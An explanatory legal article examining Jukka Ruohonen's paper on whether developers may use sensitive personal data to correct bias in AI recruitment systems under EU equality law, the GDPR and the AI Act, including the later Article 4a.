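# Jukka Ruohonen on algorithmic fairness in EU regulations

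## Ruohonen's paper and the laws it reads

Research on algorithmic fairness studies how computer systems that score, rank or select people come to treat some groups worse than others, and what developers can do about it. A standard example is recruitment, where employers sort applications with machine learning systems (programs that infer their rules from past examples). A system that learned from poor examples can reject suitable people because of their sex, age or ethnic origin, which can break equality law in the European Union. Preventing this is also legally difficult, because a developer who wants to check how a system treats an ethnic minority needs to know which applicants belong to it, and EU data protection law generally forbids collecting that information.

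In *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, Jukka Ruohonen (2024) asks whether developers may lawfully use sensitive personal data to correct such biases. He works through eight hypothetical cases and concludes that they sometimes may, under certain conditions. He posted the short paper in November 2024 and revised it in December.

Ruohonen studies law from an engineering background. The author profile *Jukka Ruohonen* lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Southern Denmark in Sønderborg, with interests in software engineering, cyber security, technology policy and the European Union. He has worked for years on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, often with Kalle Hjerppe. Ruohonen supervised Hjerppe's doctoral research, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Data Protection Software Engineering Techniques*.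 The two have studied the fines that authorities impose under the GDPR and, in 2025, mapped its requirements against those of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

### Scope and definitions

Ruohonen divides writers on biased systems into "formalists", who approach fairness through mathematical models of algorithms, and "theorists", who connect it to law, philosophy and ethics. He sides with the theorists, and the paper contains no fairness formula. Its three definitions determine much of the analysis that follows.

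Ruohonen uses "AI system" to mean automated decision-making based on machine learning. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), also covers systems that aren't trained on data, but the difference matters little here because the recruitment tools he has in mind do learn from data.

Ruohonen reduces fairness to the absence of discrimination in recruitment. In his examples, an applicant might lose out because of religion, gender, mother tongue or political opinions. The paper does not address whether the ranking is accurate or whether a rejected candidate deserves an explanation.

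Finally, bias means statistical bias, which occurs when a sample does not represent the larger population. If women make up half of the applicants for a kind of job but a tenth of the records in the training data, the data are biased in this sense. Ruohonen says he chose this definition to simplify the analysis and to bring in the GDPR, since the obvious remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to collect more personal data. The definition is narrow. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, treats biased sampling as only one of several ways discrimination can arise.

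### Equality law

The legal starting point is Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists. The list includes sex, race, language, political opinion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and the words "such as" leave it open to other grounds.

Two European Union directives (laws that each member state must carry into its own legislation) turn part of this into detailed rules. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers racial and ethnic origin, and *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment. Both apply to public and private employers and expressly cover selection criteria and recruitment conditions, so an employer who ranks applicants with software has the same duties as one who ranks them by hand.

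The directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when an employer treats one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. The other person may be hypothetical, so it is enough that the employer would have treated someone else better. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, a rule that applicants must be able to work on Saturdays applies to everyone but particularly disadvantages observant Jews, so the employer would have to show that the job needs Saturday work. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, although member states may make exceptions for genuine occupational requirements and broader ones for age.

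Neither definition mentions intent, which matters for machine learning because a developer may not know that a pattern in the data works against some group. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that general equality law applies even when the discrimination is indirect or accidental. The organisation that uses the system remains responsible to the victim, even if it later brings a claim against the developer.

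Statistics can decide such disputes, because national rules may let a claimant use them to prove indirect discrimination. Once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer generally has to prove that there was none. An employer that has never measured how its system treats different ethnic groups will have little evidence to offer.

Ruohonen writes that two EU laws address non-discrimination explicitly, but neither directive lists sex among its grounds. For recruitment, he omits a third, the European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), on equal treatment of men and women at work. It covers access to employment and promotion, according to a summary by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. The omission does not weaken his later argument about gender, because EU law does prohibit sex discrimination at work, but a developer who read only the two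 directives he cites would not find that prohibition.

These protections are a minimum, and member states may protect more grounds than the directives do. Ruohonen draws on Chopin and Germaine's (2024) survey for the European Commission, *A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2023*, to show how much national laws differ. Some states keep a narrow list of grounds and others a long one; Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France, for instance, add trade union membership.

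This complicates fairness testing for a company that wants to sell one recruitment system across the EU. A fairness test compares how a system treats people with and without some trait, so the developer has to choose the traits first. A system that passes on every ground in the directives may still discriminate unlawfully against union members in Belgium. Testing for union membership everywhere is also difficult, because the developer would be collecting membership data in countries that do not list it as a protected ground, and the GDPR treats that data as sensitive.

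Because the lists are long, Ruohonen also criticizes technical fairness research for often comparing just two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. Real applicants belong to several groups at once, and the traits may correlate. Even six traits with two values each give 64 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 applicants would average fewer than 16 people per combination.

### The AI Act's duty to look for bias

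Equality law mostly operates after someone has suffered harm. The AI Act adds a duty to look for problems before harm occurs. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for recruitment, promotion and dismissal. The duty that concerns Ruohonen falls on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market. It does not fall on the deployer, who uses the system and is usually the employer in these cases.

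The wording is in Article 10, which the European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 2(f) requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, negatively affect fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination prohibited by Union law. It singles out cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". In recruitment, this would happen if a system recommended certain applicants, the employer hired them, and their records were used to train the system again. Paragraph 2(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

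Paragraph 2(f) covers biases based on their likely effects, whatever their origin, whereas Ruohonen's own definition is closer to paragraph 3, which requires data sets to be sufficiently representative. The reference to Union law also fits badly with the national differences he describes. Belgian law forbids discrimination against trade union members, but it is not obvious that Union law does, though the Charter's open list leaves room for argument. A provider who wanted to test for that discrimination would probably have to rely on the reference to fundamental rights instead.

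Providers of recruitment systems do not have to comply with Article 10 yet. When Ruohonen wrote, the deadline was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes recruitment. The reasons given in its recitals are delays with technical standards and national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

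If a provider lawfully puts a recruitment system on the market before 2 December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Further copies of the same type and model share this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Equality law and the GDPR apply to all of these systems in the meantime.

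### The GDPR and the dilemma

Any use of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Ruohonen thinks that private companies probably rely on consent most. For sensitive data a legal basis is not enough. Article 9 generally prohibits the processing of data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data that serve to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Ten exceptions lift the ban, and a developer must fit within one of them. (The ban does not rank high among the legal reasons for GDPR fines. Ruohonen suggests that the exceptions may partly explain this, though he notes that nobody has fully investigated it.)

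The dilemma behind the paper follows. A provider has to look for discrimination against, say, Muslim applicants, and the information that would reveal it is information that the provider generally may not collect. Ruohonen finds the same tension within the GDPR, whose recital 71 warns against discriminatory effects from the use of sensitive data. He overstates it slightly, however, when he writes that the audits concern "exactly those data categories". The lists overlap, but they do not coincide:

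| Trait | EU equality directive | Named in Charter Article 21 | Sensitive data under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | 2000/43/EC | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | 2000/78/EC | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | 2000/78/EC | Yes | Usually, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | 2000/78/EC | Yes | Yes |
| Age | 2000/78/EC | Yes | No |
| Sex | 2006/54/EC | Yes | No |
| Political opinions | None | Yes | Yes |
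| Language | None | Yes | No |
| Trade union membership | None | No | Yes |

The developer needs only an ordinary legal basis to process data on age and sex. The dilemma is sharpest in the first four rows, where EU law forbids employers to discriminate on a trait but also restricts the data that would show whether they do.

Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius asked in 2023 whether the GDPR needs a new exception for using sensitive data to counter bias. Ruohonen replies that the AI Act has largely addressed this concern by letting providers of high-risk AI systems use such data for that purpose under six conditions. The Digital Omnibus has since moved these conditions to a new Article 4a.

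### Argumentative compliance

Ruohonen uses an approach he calls argumentative compliance to decide whether a developer complies with these laws. It comes from software engineering, particularly requirements engineering, which establishes what a system must do. The approach draws on argumentation theory, from which Ruohonen takes only two patterns of reasoning.

He calls one of them necessary conditions. Usually, a measure counts as necessary if the developer could not have reached the goal without it. Ruohonen replaces goals with legal validity and asks, for each measure in a case, whether one can reasonably deduce that it is legally invalid. A developer who took measures m₁, …, mₙ complies if and only if all of them are valid.

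The other pattern, compensating measures, involves checking whether the developer could have done something else. Ruohonen ties it directly to the AI Act, which lets a provider use sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

Suppose a provider records the religion of 2,000 past applicants to test a ranking system. Under the first pattern, one checks conditions such as the legal basis, the Article 9 exception and the security of the records, and the processing is not allowed if any of them is unmet. Under the second, one asks whether the provider could have found and corrected the same bias using anonymised records. If so, it should not have collected the data, however carefully it handled them.

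The method therefore makes non-compliance easier to establish than compliance. One defect proves non-compliance, so a negative verdict can be short and fairly firm. A positive verdict requires every measure to pass, including those that a brief hypothetical case leaves out, so Ruohonen writes that compliance "can be reasonably assumed" if the remaining requirements are met.

He also assumes that the engineers are professional and ethical, have already detected a bias during development, and want to correct it. These assumptions exclude bad faith, but they also leave out a hard part of the problem, because a developer with no data on applicants' religion or ethnic origin may be unable to detect the bias.

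## When sensitive data may be used to correct bias

A developer who wants to correct a bias with personal data must first determine whether the data are sensitive, and then which legal basis in Article 6 of the GDPR covers their use. The test ends there for data on age or sex, which are not classed as sensitive. For sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, the developer must also identify an Article 9 exception that lifts the ban on using them, and then meet all the conditions that the AI Act adds.

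The second question is easy to overlook because EU lawmakers also call the AI Act's own permission a "legal basis" in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus (the numbered explanations before an act's binding articles). But that permission applies in addition to the GDPR, so the developer still needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Van Bekkum (2025) compares four of them in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. Consent is doubtful where one side has power over the other. A public task suits public bodies better than companies. Legitimate interests could cover bias testing, but the developer would have to inform people and let them object, and if many objected, the sample might no longer be representative. Van Bekkum finds a legal obligation most plausible because Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias.

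The delay to Article 10 weakens this argument for now. The duty does not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027, so a provider that tests one before then is preparing for an obligation rather than fulfilling it. Legitimate interests may be the safer legal basis until then.

### The six conditions

When Ruohonen wrote, the AI Act's permission was in Article 10(5). It allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data exceptionally, as far as this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they met all six of these conditions:

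- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for detecting and correcting the bias.
- (b) Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (such as replacing names with codes).
- (c) The provider secures the data, controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality.
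- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) The provider's GDPR records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have achieved the aim.

Conditions (b) to (f) overlap with principles already in the GDPR, as van Bekkum points out. They may still be hard to meet. Ruohonen doubts that developers will find the security requirements easy, since researchers have often found that software engineers lack security knowledge.

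Condition (a) makes sensitive data a last resort. Anonymised data no longer relate to an identifiable person, and synthetic data are artificial records that reproduce the statistical patterns of real ones. Ruohonen infers that developers must consider both alternatives as early as the training phase, and that the GDPR does not apply if either is enough, because neither is personal data. Van Bekkum is more cautious about synthetic data, whose status as personal data depends on whether anyone can link them to a real person.

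To generate artificial applicants who resemble real ones in ethnic origin and career history, a developer first needs a sample of real applicants that records their ethnic origin. As van Bekkum notes, the developer may therefore need the exception to produce the data that would make the exception unnecessary.

An alternative must also be effective under this condition. Published statistics on ethnicity by postcode, for instance, describe all residents of an area, who may be quite different from the applicants for a particular job. A provider could reasonably reject such statistics as a substitute, but would have to record why.

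Under condition (e), the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Ruohonen takes this to mean that developers can use sensitive data only during training. He worries that this fits badly with practice, because developers continuously retrain many models after launch. If a provider corrects an ethnic bias in January, deletes the data and retrains the system on new applicants in June, the bias may return, and the provider would no longer have the records that could reveal it.

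His reading is slightly stricter than the text, which ties deletion to correcting the bias, not to the end of training. After retraining, a provider could argue that it has a new bias to look for, and could then collect new data with a new justification. Van Bekkum thinks the rule also permits a provider to make a synthetic test set before it deletes the original data, but the provider cannot keep the originals in reserve. According to van Bekkum, lawmakers chose the words "detection and correction" to prevent providers from processing sensitive data throughout a system's life.

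The provider's duties continue, however. *It's complicated* (2025), a study of how the AI Act relates to fairness research, cites Article 15(4), which requires safeguards against feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after launch. The provider of such a system must keep fulfilling this duty after losing access to data that would help, so Ruohonen's worry is justified even if his reading is too strict.

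### Ethnic bias and the public interest

Ruohonen considers the correction of ethnic bias the most important of his eight cases. In this case, the developers of a recruitment system have found that it disadvantages an ethnic minority, and they want to collect data on ethnic origin to correct this. He looks for the exception they need in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, which covers processing necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

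Ruohonen relies on recital 70 of the AI Act. Under the recital, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), providers should be able to process sensitive data for bias correction "as a matter of substantial public interest". The recital also refers directly to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. Ruohonen concludes that one can reasonably assume developers comply if they meet the six conditions and the GDPR's other requirements.

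A recital alone is not enough for this step, because it explains the reasons for an act but is not itself law, as *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) notes of the GDPR's preamble. Article 9(2)(g) also requires the processing to have a basis in Union or national law. That law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and provide suitable and specific safeguards. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) had earlier suggested that correcting bias might already qualify as a substantial public interest. Perhaps it did, but a developer would still have needed a law that authorised the processing.

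Article 10(5) of the AI Act is, as van Bekkum argues, the "Union law" that Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR requires, and its six conditions can serve as the safeguards. The recital is then needed only to identify which GDPR exception Article 10(5) puts into effect, and interpreting a binding article is a normal use of a recital. Ruohonen's conclusion is better than his argument for it, because he cites the recital rather than the article for the public interest itself.

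Article 10(5) seems to have supplied its own exception to the GDPR, although it applied "in addition to" the GDPR and could be read as only adding conditions. Ruohonen comes close to that second reading when he writes that developers must meet the six conditions and also pick a valid exception from the GDPR. But the provision would then have permitted very little, because the other exceptions rarely fit. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected "without prejudice to" Article 4a, the successor of Article 10(5). That reservation would be pointless if Article 4a added nothing to what the GDPR already allowed.

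Ruohonen left open how regulators would interpret the public interest in this context. The EU's data protection authorities have since given their view in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Both treat Article 10(5) and Article 4a as governing a specific case of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). Their opinion does not bind the courts, but it gives this part of his conclusion considerably more support than it had in 2024.

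### Did the AI Act solve the problem?

Ruohonen holds that the AI Act "largely addressed" the need for a new GDPR exception. Whether it did depends on the gaps that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius identified in a 2023 paper, which van Bekkum reprinted in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They examined the existing exceptions that might help a company test its AI system and found that almost none did. Consent is usually invalid in recruitment. The exception for legal claims covers concrete disputes, not precautions against future ones. The exceptions for employment law, substantial public interest, and research or statistics all depend on a further law. As far as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew, neither the EU nor any current member state had passed such a law for testing AI systems, although the United Kingdom, which had left the EU, had done so.

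Future of Privacy Forum's *Workplace Discrimination and Equal Opportunity* calls it a "myth" that the GDPR prevents employers from monitoring equality, and argues that they need sensitive data to comply with equality law and defend themselves against claims. This is a good argument that employers need the data, but it does not establish that they may collect it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that they found no detailed legal argument that the GDPR allows this. They mention as a possible complication that Finnish law requires employers to assess how far they achieve equality, but they did not know whether lawmakers meant this to cover AI systems.

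Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found valid arguments on both sides of whether an exception was desirable. An exception would let organisations discover unintended discrimination. They summarise the case against it in *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an article for the IAPP, a professional association. Stored sensitive data can leak or lead to further stigmatisation, and organisations could use bias testing as a pretext for collecting it. The technical methods are also immature, so a company might collect data on everyone's ethnic origin and still fail to build a fair system.

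Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows only providers to process sensitive data to correct bias, and only for high-risk AI systems. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) had already observed both limits in the draft. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that a Dutch dating app could and should adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not high-risk under the AI Act, so the company could not use Article 10(5) to process data on its users' ethnic origin.

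Van Bekkum finds further gaps in the exception, even for high-risk systems. Deployers could not rely on it, although an employer using a system often knows more than the provider about how it treats job applicants. The exception covered only biases in training, validation and testing data, not those that arise from the algorithm or its use. The Act also does not specify which biases a provider must correct. According to the IAPP article, it is doubtful, for example, that lawmakers wanted providers to process trade union membership, except in very specific employment contexts. Recruitment in a country such as Belgium, which prohibits discrimination against union members, might be one of those contexts, but a provider could not be sure.

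Ruohonen's phrase "largely addressed" is therefore fair for the case he has in mind, where the provider of a recruitment system corrects an unrepresentative data set before launch. But when he wrote it, the phrase was too optimistic as a general answer to the 2023 paper.

### Necessity and proportionality

Ruohonen expects much to depend on how courts and regulators interpret necessity. He cites *Huber v Germany* (C-524/06), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2008 under the GDPR's predecessor. Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, wanted the authorities to delete his details from a central register of foreign residents. The Court accepted that Germany might need the register to apply its residence rules, but only if the register held no more data than those rules required and if centralising the data helped the authorities apply them more effectively. It did not accept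 that Germany needed records of identifiable people to compile statistics, because anonymous information was enough.

The point about statistics complicates bias testing, which is also statistical. A developer needs to know whether the system rejects Roma applicants more often than others, not whether a particular applicant is Roma. But to calculate that rate, someone has to link each applicant's ethnic origin to the system's decision about them, and general population statistics cannot provide that link. *Huber* is therefore a stronger argument for anonymising the records as soon as they are linked than for never collecting them.

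The AI Act sets a higher standard than *Huber* by requiring strict necessity. Van Bekkum explains this standard through two other judgments. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court found a measure unnecessary because less intrusive ones could still have contributed effectively to the same goal. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it criticised the EU's Data Retention Directive for lacking precise rules to limit the interference to what was strictly necessary. Van Bekkum infers that a provider must define in advance which bias it is looking for and how it will use the data, and that it should choose the least intrusive method, testing only a sample where that is enough.

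Suppose a provider suspects that its system shortlists 30% of majority applicants but only 24% of minority applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 855 people in each group. If it recorded the ethnic origin of 50,000 applicants for this test alone, it would struggle to justify all those records as strictly necessary.

Proportionality also requires that the benefit justify the intrusion, even when no less intrusive method exists. Ruohonen calls the concept important but does not develop it. A provider might, for example, be able to test for religious bias only by asking thousands of people about their religion, but this could be excessive if the system fills only a handful of jobs.

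Providers have little guidance for making these judgements. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), discussing the draft Act, notes that there is none on applying necessity to bias correction and warns that providers may interpret necessity inconsistently, which would harm data protection. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS reported that the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact.

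### Article 4a

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The first of the new article's two paragraphs keeps the old rule for providers of high-risk AI systems, and the second extends it to others.

| | Article 10(5) | Article 4a(1) | Article 4a(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deployers of high-risk AI systems; providers and deployers of other AI systems and models |
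| Standard | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Biases covered | Those in Article 10(2)(f) | Those in Article 10(2)(f) | The same kinds, written out in full |
| Conditions (a) to (f) | All six | All six | All six |
| Duty to test for bias | Separate duty in Article 10(2) | Separate duty in Article 10(2) | None |

The conditions have hardly changed. Conditions (a), (e) and (f) keep their substance and essentially their wording, so sensitive data remain a last resort, the data must be deleted once the bias is corrected, and the provider must record its reasons. In (b), (c) and (d), which cover security, access and other parties, the drafters changed only the grammar. The problem with deletion and retraining therefore remains.

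The extension matters most for employers. Employers that use a recruitment system can now process sensitive data to check how it treats their own applicants, which Article 10(5) did not allow. Article 4a(2) does not mention training, validation or testing data, so it appears to cover biases that emerge only in use. This closes part of the gap that van Bekkum identified, though employers still cannot pass the data to the provider and must delete them after correcting the bias.

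Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to detect or correct bias, and this affects the legal basis under Article 6. A provider of a high-risk system will be able to point to its duty under Article 10(2), but that article places no equivalent duty on an employer. A private employer will probably have to rely on legitimate interests, with the risk that applicants object. The employer therefore gains an exception under Article 9 but has a weaker legal basis under Article 6 than the provider.

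In recital 9, the European Union's lawmakers explain that Article 4a should apply from the AI Act's general application date, so that providers can lawfully test for bias while they prepare for the high-risk duties that begin later.

### What the data protection authorities asked for

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 was looser than the final text. It would have let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when "necessary", and everyone else when "necessary and proportionate". The EDPB and EDPS supported a wider exception in principle, because no list of high-risk systems can be complete and uncorrected bias may endanger more people than the testing does. But they wanted strict necessity to apply to everyone, and lawmakers restored it in both paragraphs.

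Lawmakers also followed the authorities in limiting Article 4a(2) to the kinds of bias that Article 10(2)(f) already covered. The EDPB and EDPS had warned that the word "may" made it unclear whether the new paragraph imposed a duty on deployers and others. The final text keeps "may" but adds the sentence that rules out a duty.

The authorities got less of what they wanted on systems that are not high-risk. They wanted lawmakers to restrict the exception to cases where the possible harm was serious enough to justify using sensitive data, and to give specific examples. Recital 9 gives one example, scoring tools that public bodies use for permits and licences. Article 4a(2) requires that a bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it sets no separate threshold for how serious the effect must be. The Dutch dating app could therefore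 probably rely on the exception now, if it meets the six conditions.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the text of the GDPR, because the Commission had put its GDPR amendments in a separate proposal, COM(2025) 837.

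## Six recruitment cases that test the rules

In six shorter cases, Ruohonen varies the facts of the ethnic bias case. In each, the developers have found a bias in a recruitment system and want personal data to correct it. He decides each case in about a paragraph, and most of his verdicts depend on a step he covers briefly or leaves out.

### Consent from applicants

The developers ask applicants for permission to use their data, including sensitive data. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people give it freely, and for sensitive data it must also be explicit. Ruohonen calls this the easiest case. Citing the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, he argues that the imbalance of power between employers and employees rules out free consent, and concludes that the developers are probably not complying. Earlier in 2020, *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* listed informed consent among the possible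 legal bases for correcting bias.

The conclusion is sound for job applicants, who may well fear that a refusal will count against them. But the provider of a recruitment system is often a software company that does not hire the applicants itself. It could pay 2,000 volunteers to submit their CVs and state their ethnic origin for a test, and the argument about power would then be weak because no job would be at stake. However, volunteers may differ from real applicants, and they can withdraw their consent at any time, which is awkward when the aim is to correct an unrepresentative sample.

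Even valid consent would probably not exempt the provider from the AI Act's six conditions. The amended Article 10(1), which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the data sets used for a high-risk system to meet the criteria in Article 4a(1). It makes no exception for data that people have agreed to provide. Once Article 10 applies, the provider would still have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

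### Age and gender

Suppose the system ranks women or older applicants too low, and the developers want to record age and gender. Neither is sensitive data, so the developers need only a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Ruohonen points out that both traits appear in EU anti-discrimination law and infers that a legal obligation "may well work" as the basis. He assumes the developers comply if they also meet the GDPR's other requirements.

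This inference derives a duty to process data from a ban on discrimination. Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR covers processing that is necessary to comply with an obligation that binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Equality law forbids the employer to discriminate, but the directives do not require anyone to record applicants' ages. If a separate software company develops the system, the employer's obligation does not bind that company.

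The EDPB has addressed a comparable problem, however. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), it accepts that Article 28(1) and (2) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, can provide this legal basis. Article 28(2) bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know to be minors, so a prohibition can sometimes justify the processing needed to obey it. But the controller has to demonstrate that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and the EDPB adds that platforms should not permanently store a user's age on the basis of Article 28 alone.

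By analogy, an employer could argue that it must compare results by age to know whether its software disadvantages older applicants. That would justify a limited test, but not a permanent record. A provider has a weaker argument until the AI Act's duty to look for bias applies, so it should probably rely on legitimate interests for now. According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which opened for public consultation in July, prompt anonymisation and deletion count in the controller's favour here. Ruohonen's verdict therefore holds, though probably on a different legal basis than he proposes.

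The case becomes harder when traits combine, as he says they do in reality. To find out how a system treats older Roma women, a developer needs age, gender and ethnic origin in one data set. Citing the Court of Justice's judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EDPB notes that a data set with both sensitive and other data counts as sensitive in full if the controller cannot process its parts separately. The stricter rules then cover age and gender too.

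### Re-use for marketing

In this case the developers collect sensitive data to correct a bias and later use them for marketing. Ruohonen finds that this breaches both the AI Act, which allows only what is strictly necessary for bias detection and correction, and the GDPR, which forbids further processing incompatible with the original purpose. He adds that the developers would probably also break the duty to delete the data after correcting the bias.

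Ruohonen's verdict is hardly in doubt, and he could have cited more rules to support it. Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-use. The Commission's 2021 draft already included these limits, as quoted in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch paper on the conflict between equality and data protection law. The DSA also bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data. According to the EDPB, this ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis and exception under the GDPR, so a user's consent would not lift it.

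His point about deletion is the least certain, because developers who used the data for marketing while still correcting the bias would not yet have had to delete it. The example is also too easy, since marketing is clearly not bias correction. A lawsuit would be a harder test. Suppose a provider has recorded the religion of 2,000 applicants and corrected a bias, and a rejected applicant then sues the employer for religious discrimination. The records might be the best evidence of how the system treated people, but Article 4a requires the provider to delete them. The provider could keep the overall results, but not the data the applicant's expert would need to check them. The GDPR has an exception for legal claims, but it is unclear whether it would allow the provider to keep the records for longer.

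### Sharing with overseas researchers

A European software group sends sensitive data to researchers abroad who specialise in unbiased AI. The GDPR allows organisations to share personal data with another controller or with a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. Ruohonen still finds a breach, because the AI Act bars sending sensitive data to other parties. The European Union kept this rule in Article 4a(1)(d), under which the data may not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".

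Ruohonen presents the case as a continuation of the cases on age, gender and ethnicity, but the rule covers only sensitive data, so his verdict is right only for ethnic origin. The group could send ages and genders abroad if it met the GDPR's ordinary requirements, including those for transfers outside the EU.

It is less clear who counts as another party. Many software companies store their data with a cloud host, which is a processor. Read literally, Article 4a would prevent a provider from uploading applicants' ethnic origin to such a host, so the provider would need its own servers. The wording supports this reading because lawmakers wrote "other parties" instead of "third parties", a term the GDPR defines to exclude processors. The EDPB and EDPS also hold that exceptions to the ban on processing sensitive data should be narrow.

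On the other hand, a processor may act only on the controller's instructions, and condition (c) already requires strict access controls. A rule against ordinary hosting would also stop many small companies from testing for bias, even though lawmakers widened the exception in 2026 so that more organisations could run such tests. The more lenient reading seems better for a cloud host, but neither Article 4a nor its recital settles the question. A cautious provider would keep the data on its own machines, or at least encrypt the data and withhold the key from the host. Researchers who choose their own aims and methods are other parties on either reading.

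The group might try to avoid the rule by replacing names with codes. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that the same data can be personal for the sender and anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. As an example of this, the EDPB describes a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. But the Court also held that a controller's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data must be judged from the controller's perspective at the time of collection. The bar on transmission also binds the provider, for whom the records remain personal, so coding the names is risky.

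Recital 69 of the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, encourages technology that brings algorithms to the data, which points to a better approach. The researchers could write the test, and the group could run it on its own machines and send back only the rejection rates for each ethnic group. Results for small ethnic groups would still need care. If they showed that the system had rejected all three Sámi applicants, anyone who knew one of them would learn that the person had been rejected.

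### Photographs in online CVs

A company collects CVs from personal websites and infers gender, age and ethnic origin from the photographs. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public, so this may look lawful at first, and Ruohonen thinks it could satisfy the AI Act in principle. But he notes that several European authorities fined Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that built its database from photographs on the internet. The Greek authority fined it €20 million in 2022. Many of the fines concerned the GDPR's principles of lawfulness and transparency. Ruohonen concludes that non-compliance "might be present".

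The comparison is imperfect because Clearview sold a tool for identifying individuals, whereas a bias test compares groups. An authority could judge the two purposes differently. But in both cases, people do not know that a company is using their pictures. Public access alone does not make this use lawful, and the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande's *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines on Web Scraping for Generative AI Training* attributes the same view to the EDPB.

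Those draft guidelines, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), do not specifically cover recruitment systems, but their reasoning is relevant. The EDPB requires an Article 9 exception for scraped sensitive data too, but sees some leeway for companies that collect such data incidentally despite measures to prevent it. A company that collects photographs to learn people's ethnic origin could not argue that it collected the sensitive data incidentally.

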